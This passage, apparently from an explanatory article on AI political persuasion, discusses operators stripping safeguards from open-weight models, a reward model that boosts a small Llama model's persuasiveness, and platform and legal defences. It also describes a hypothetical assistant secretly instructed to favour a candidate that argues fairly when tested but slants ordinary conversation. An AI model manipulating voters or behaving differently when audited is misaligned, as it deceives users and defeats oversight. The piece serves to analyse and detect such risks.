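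### When the operator controls the model

Most of these safeguards depend on a developer controlling how people use its model, but anyone can download and modify an open model. In the British study, Hackenburg and colleagues tested a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which is small enough to run without a data centre. They used a reward model to raise its effect from about 6 to 9 points, level with a leading commercial model of August 2024.

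Building the reward model took more than 56,000 conversations with participants, which would be a serious obstacle for a small group. But once someone has built one, others could copy it easily. A refusal by OpenAI or Anthropic wouldn't affect such a system, and its operator could delete an instruction to be accurate. In its framework, Google DeepMind acknowledges the general problem that anyone who obtains a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) may be able to remove its safeguards.

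An operator of this kind still needs to reach people. Social networks and messaging services can verify accounts, limit automated messages and remove networks of fake users. Hackenburg and colleagues expect these barriers to get stronger as AI improves. These measures limit how many people an operator reaches, so they work equally well against generic and personalized arguments. But identity checks can exclude people who have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as dissidents.

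The law still applies to operators who can be identified. A party that runs its own chatbot can be required to disclose that the chatbot is an AI, keep records of its claims and correct its errors, whichever model it uses. If a foreign influence operation ignores the law, the remaining defences are controlling access to platforms, corrections from other sources and aids that listeners choose to use.

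An AI company could also secretly instruct its own assistant to favour a candidate. It already has an audience, so it wouldn't need to get past any platform's checks. Outside researchers could look for such bias by asking the assistant to argue for and against many candidates and policies, then comparing the number and accuracy of the claims on each side. They should also ask neutral questions, since a biased assistant might argue both sides fairly when asked but favour one in ordinary conversation. A few hundred test accounts could be enough to find a slant that every user gets, but to find one aimed only at certain users, researchers would need access to the assistant's instructions or records of real conversations.
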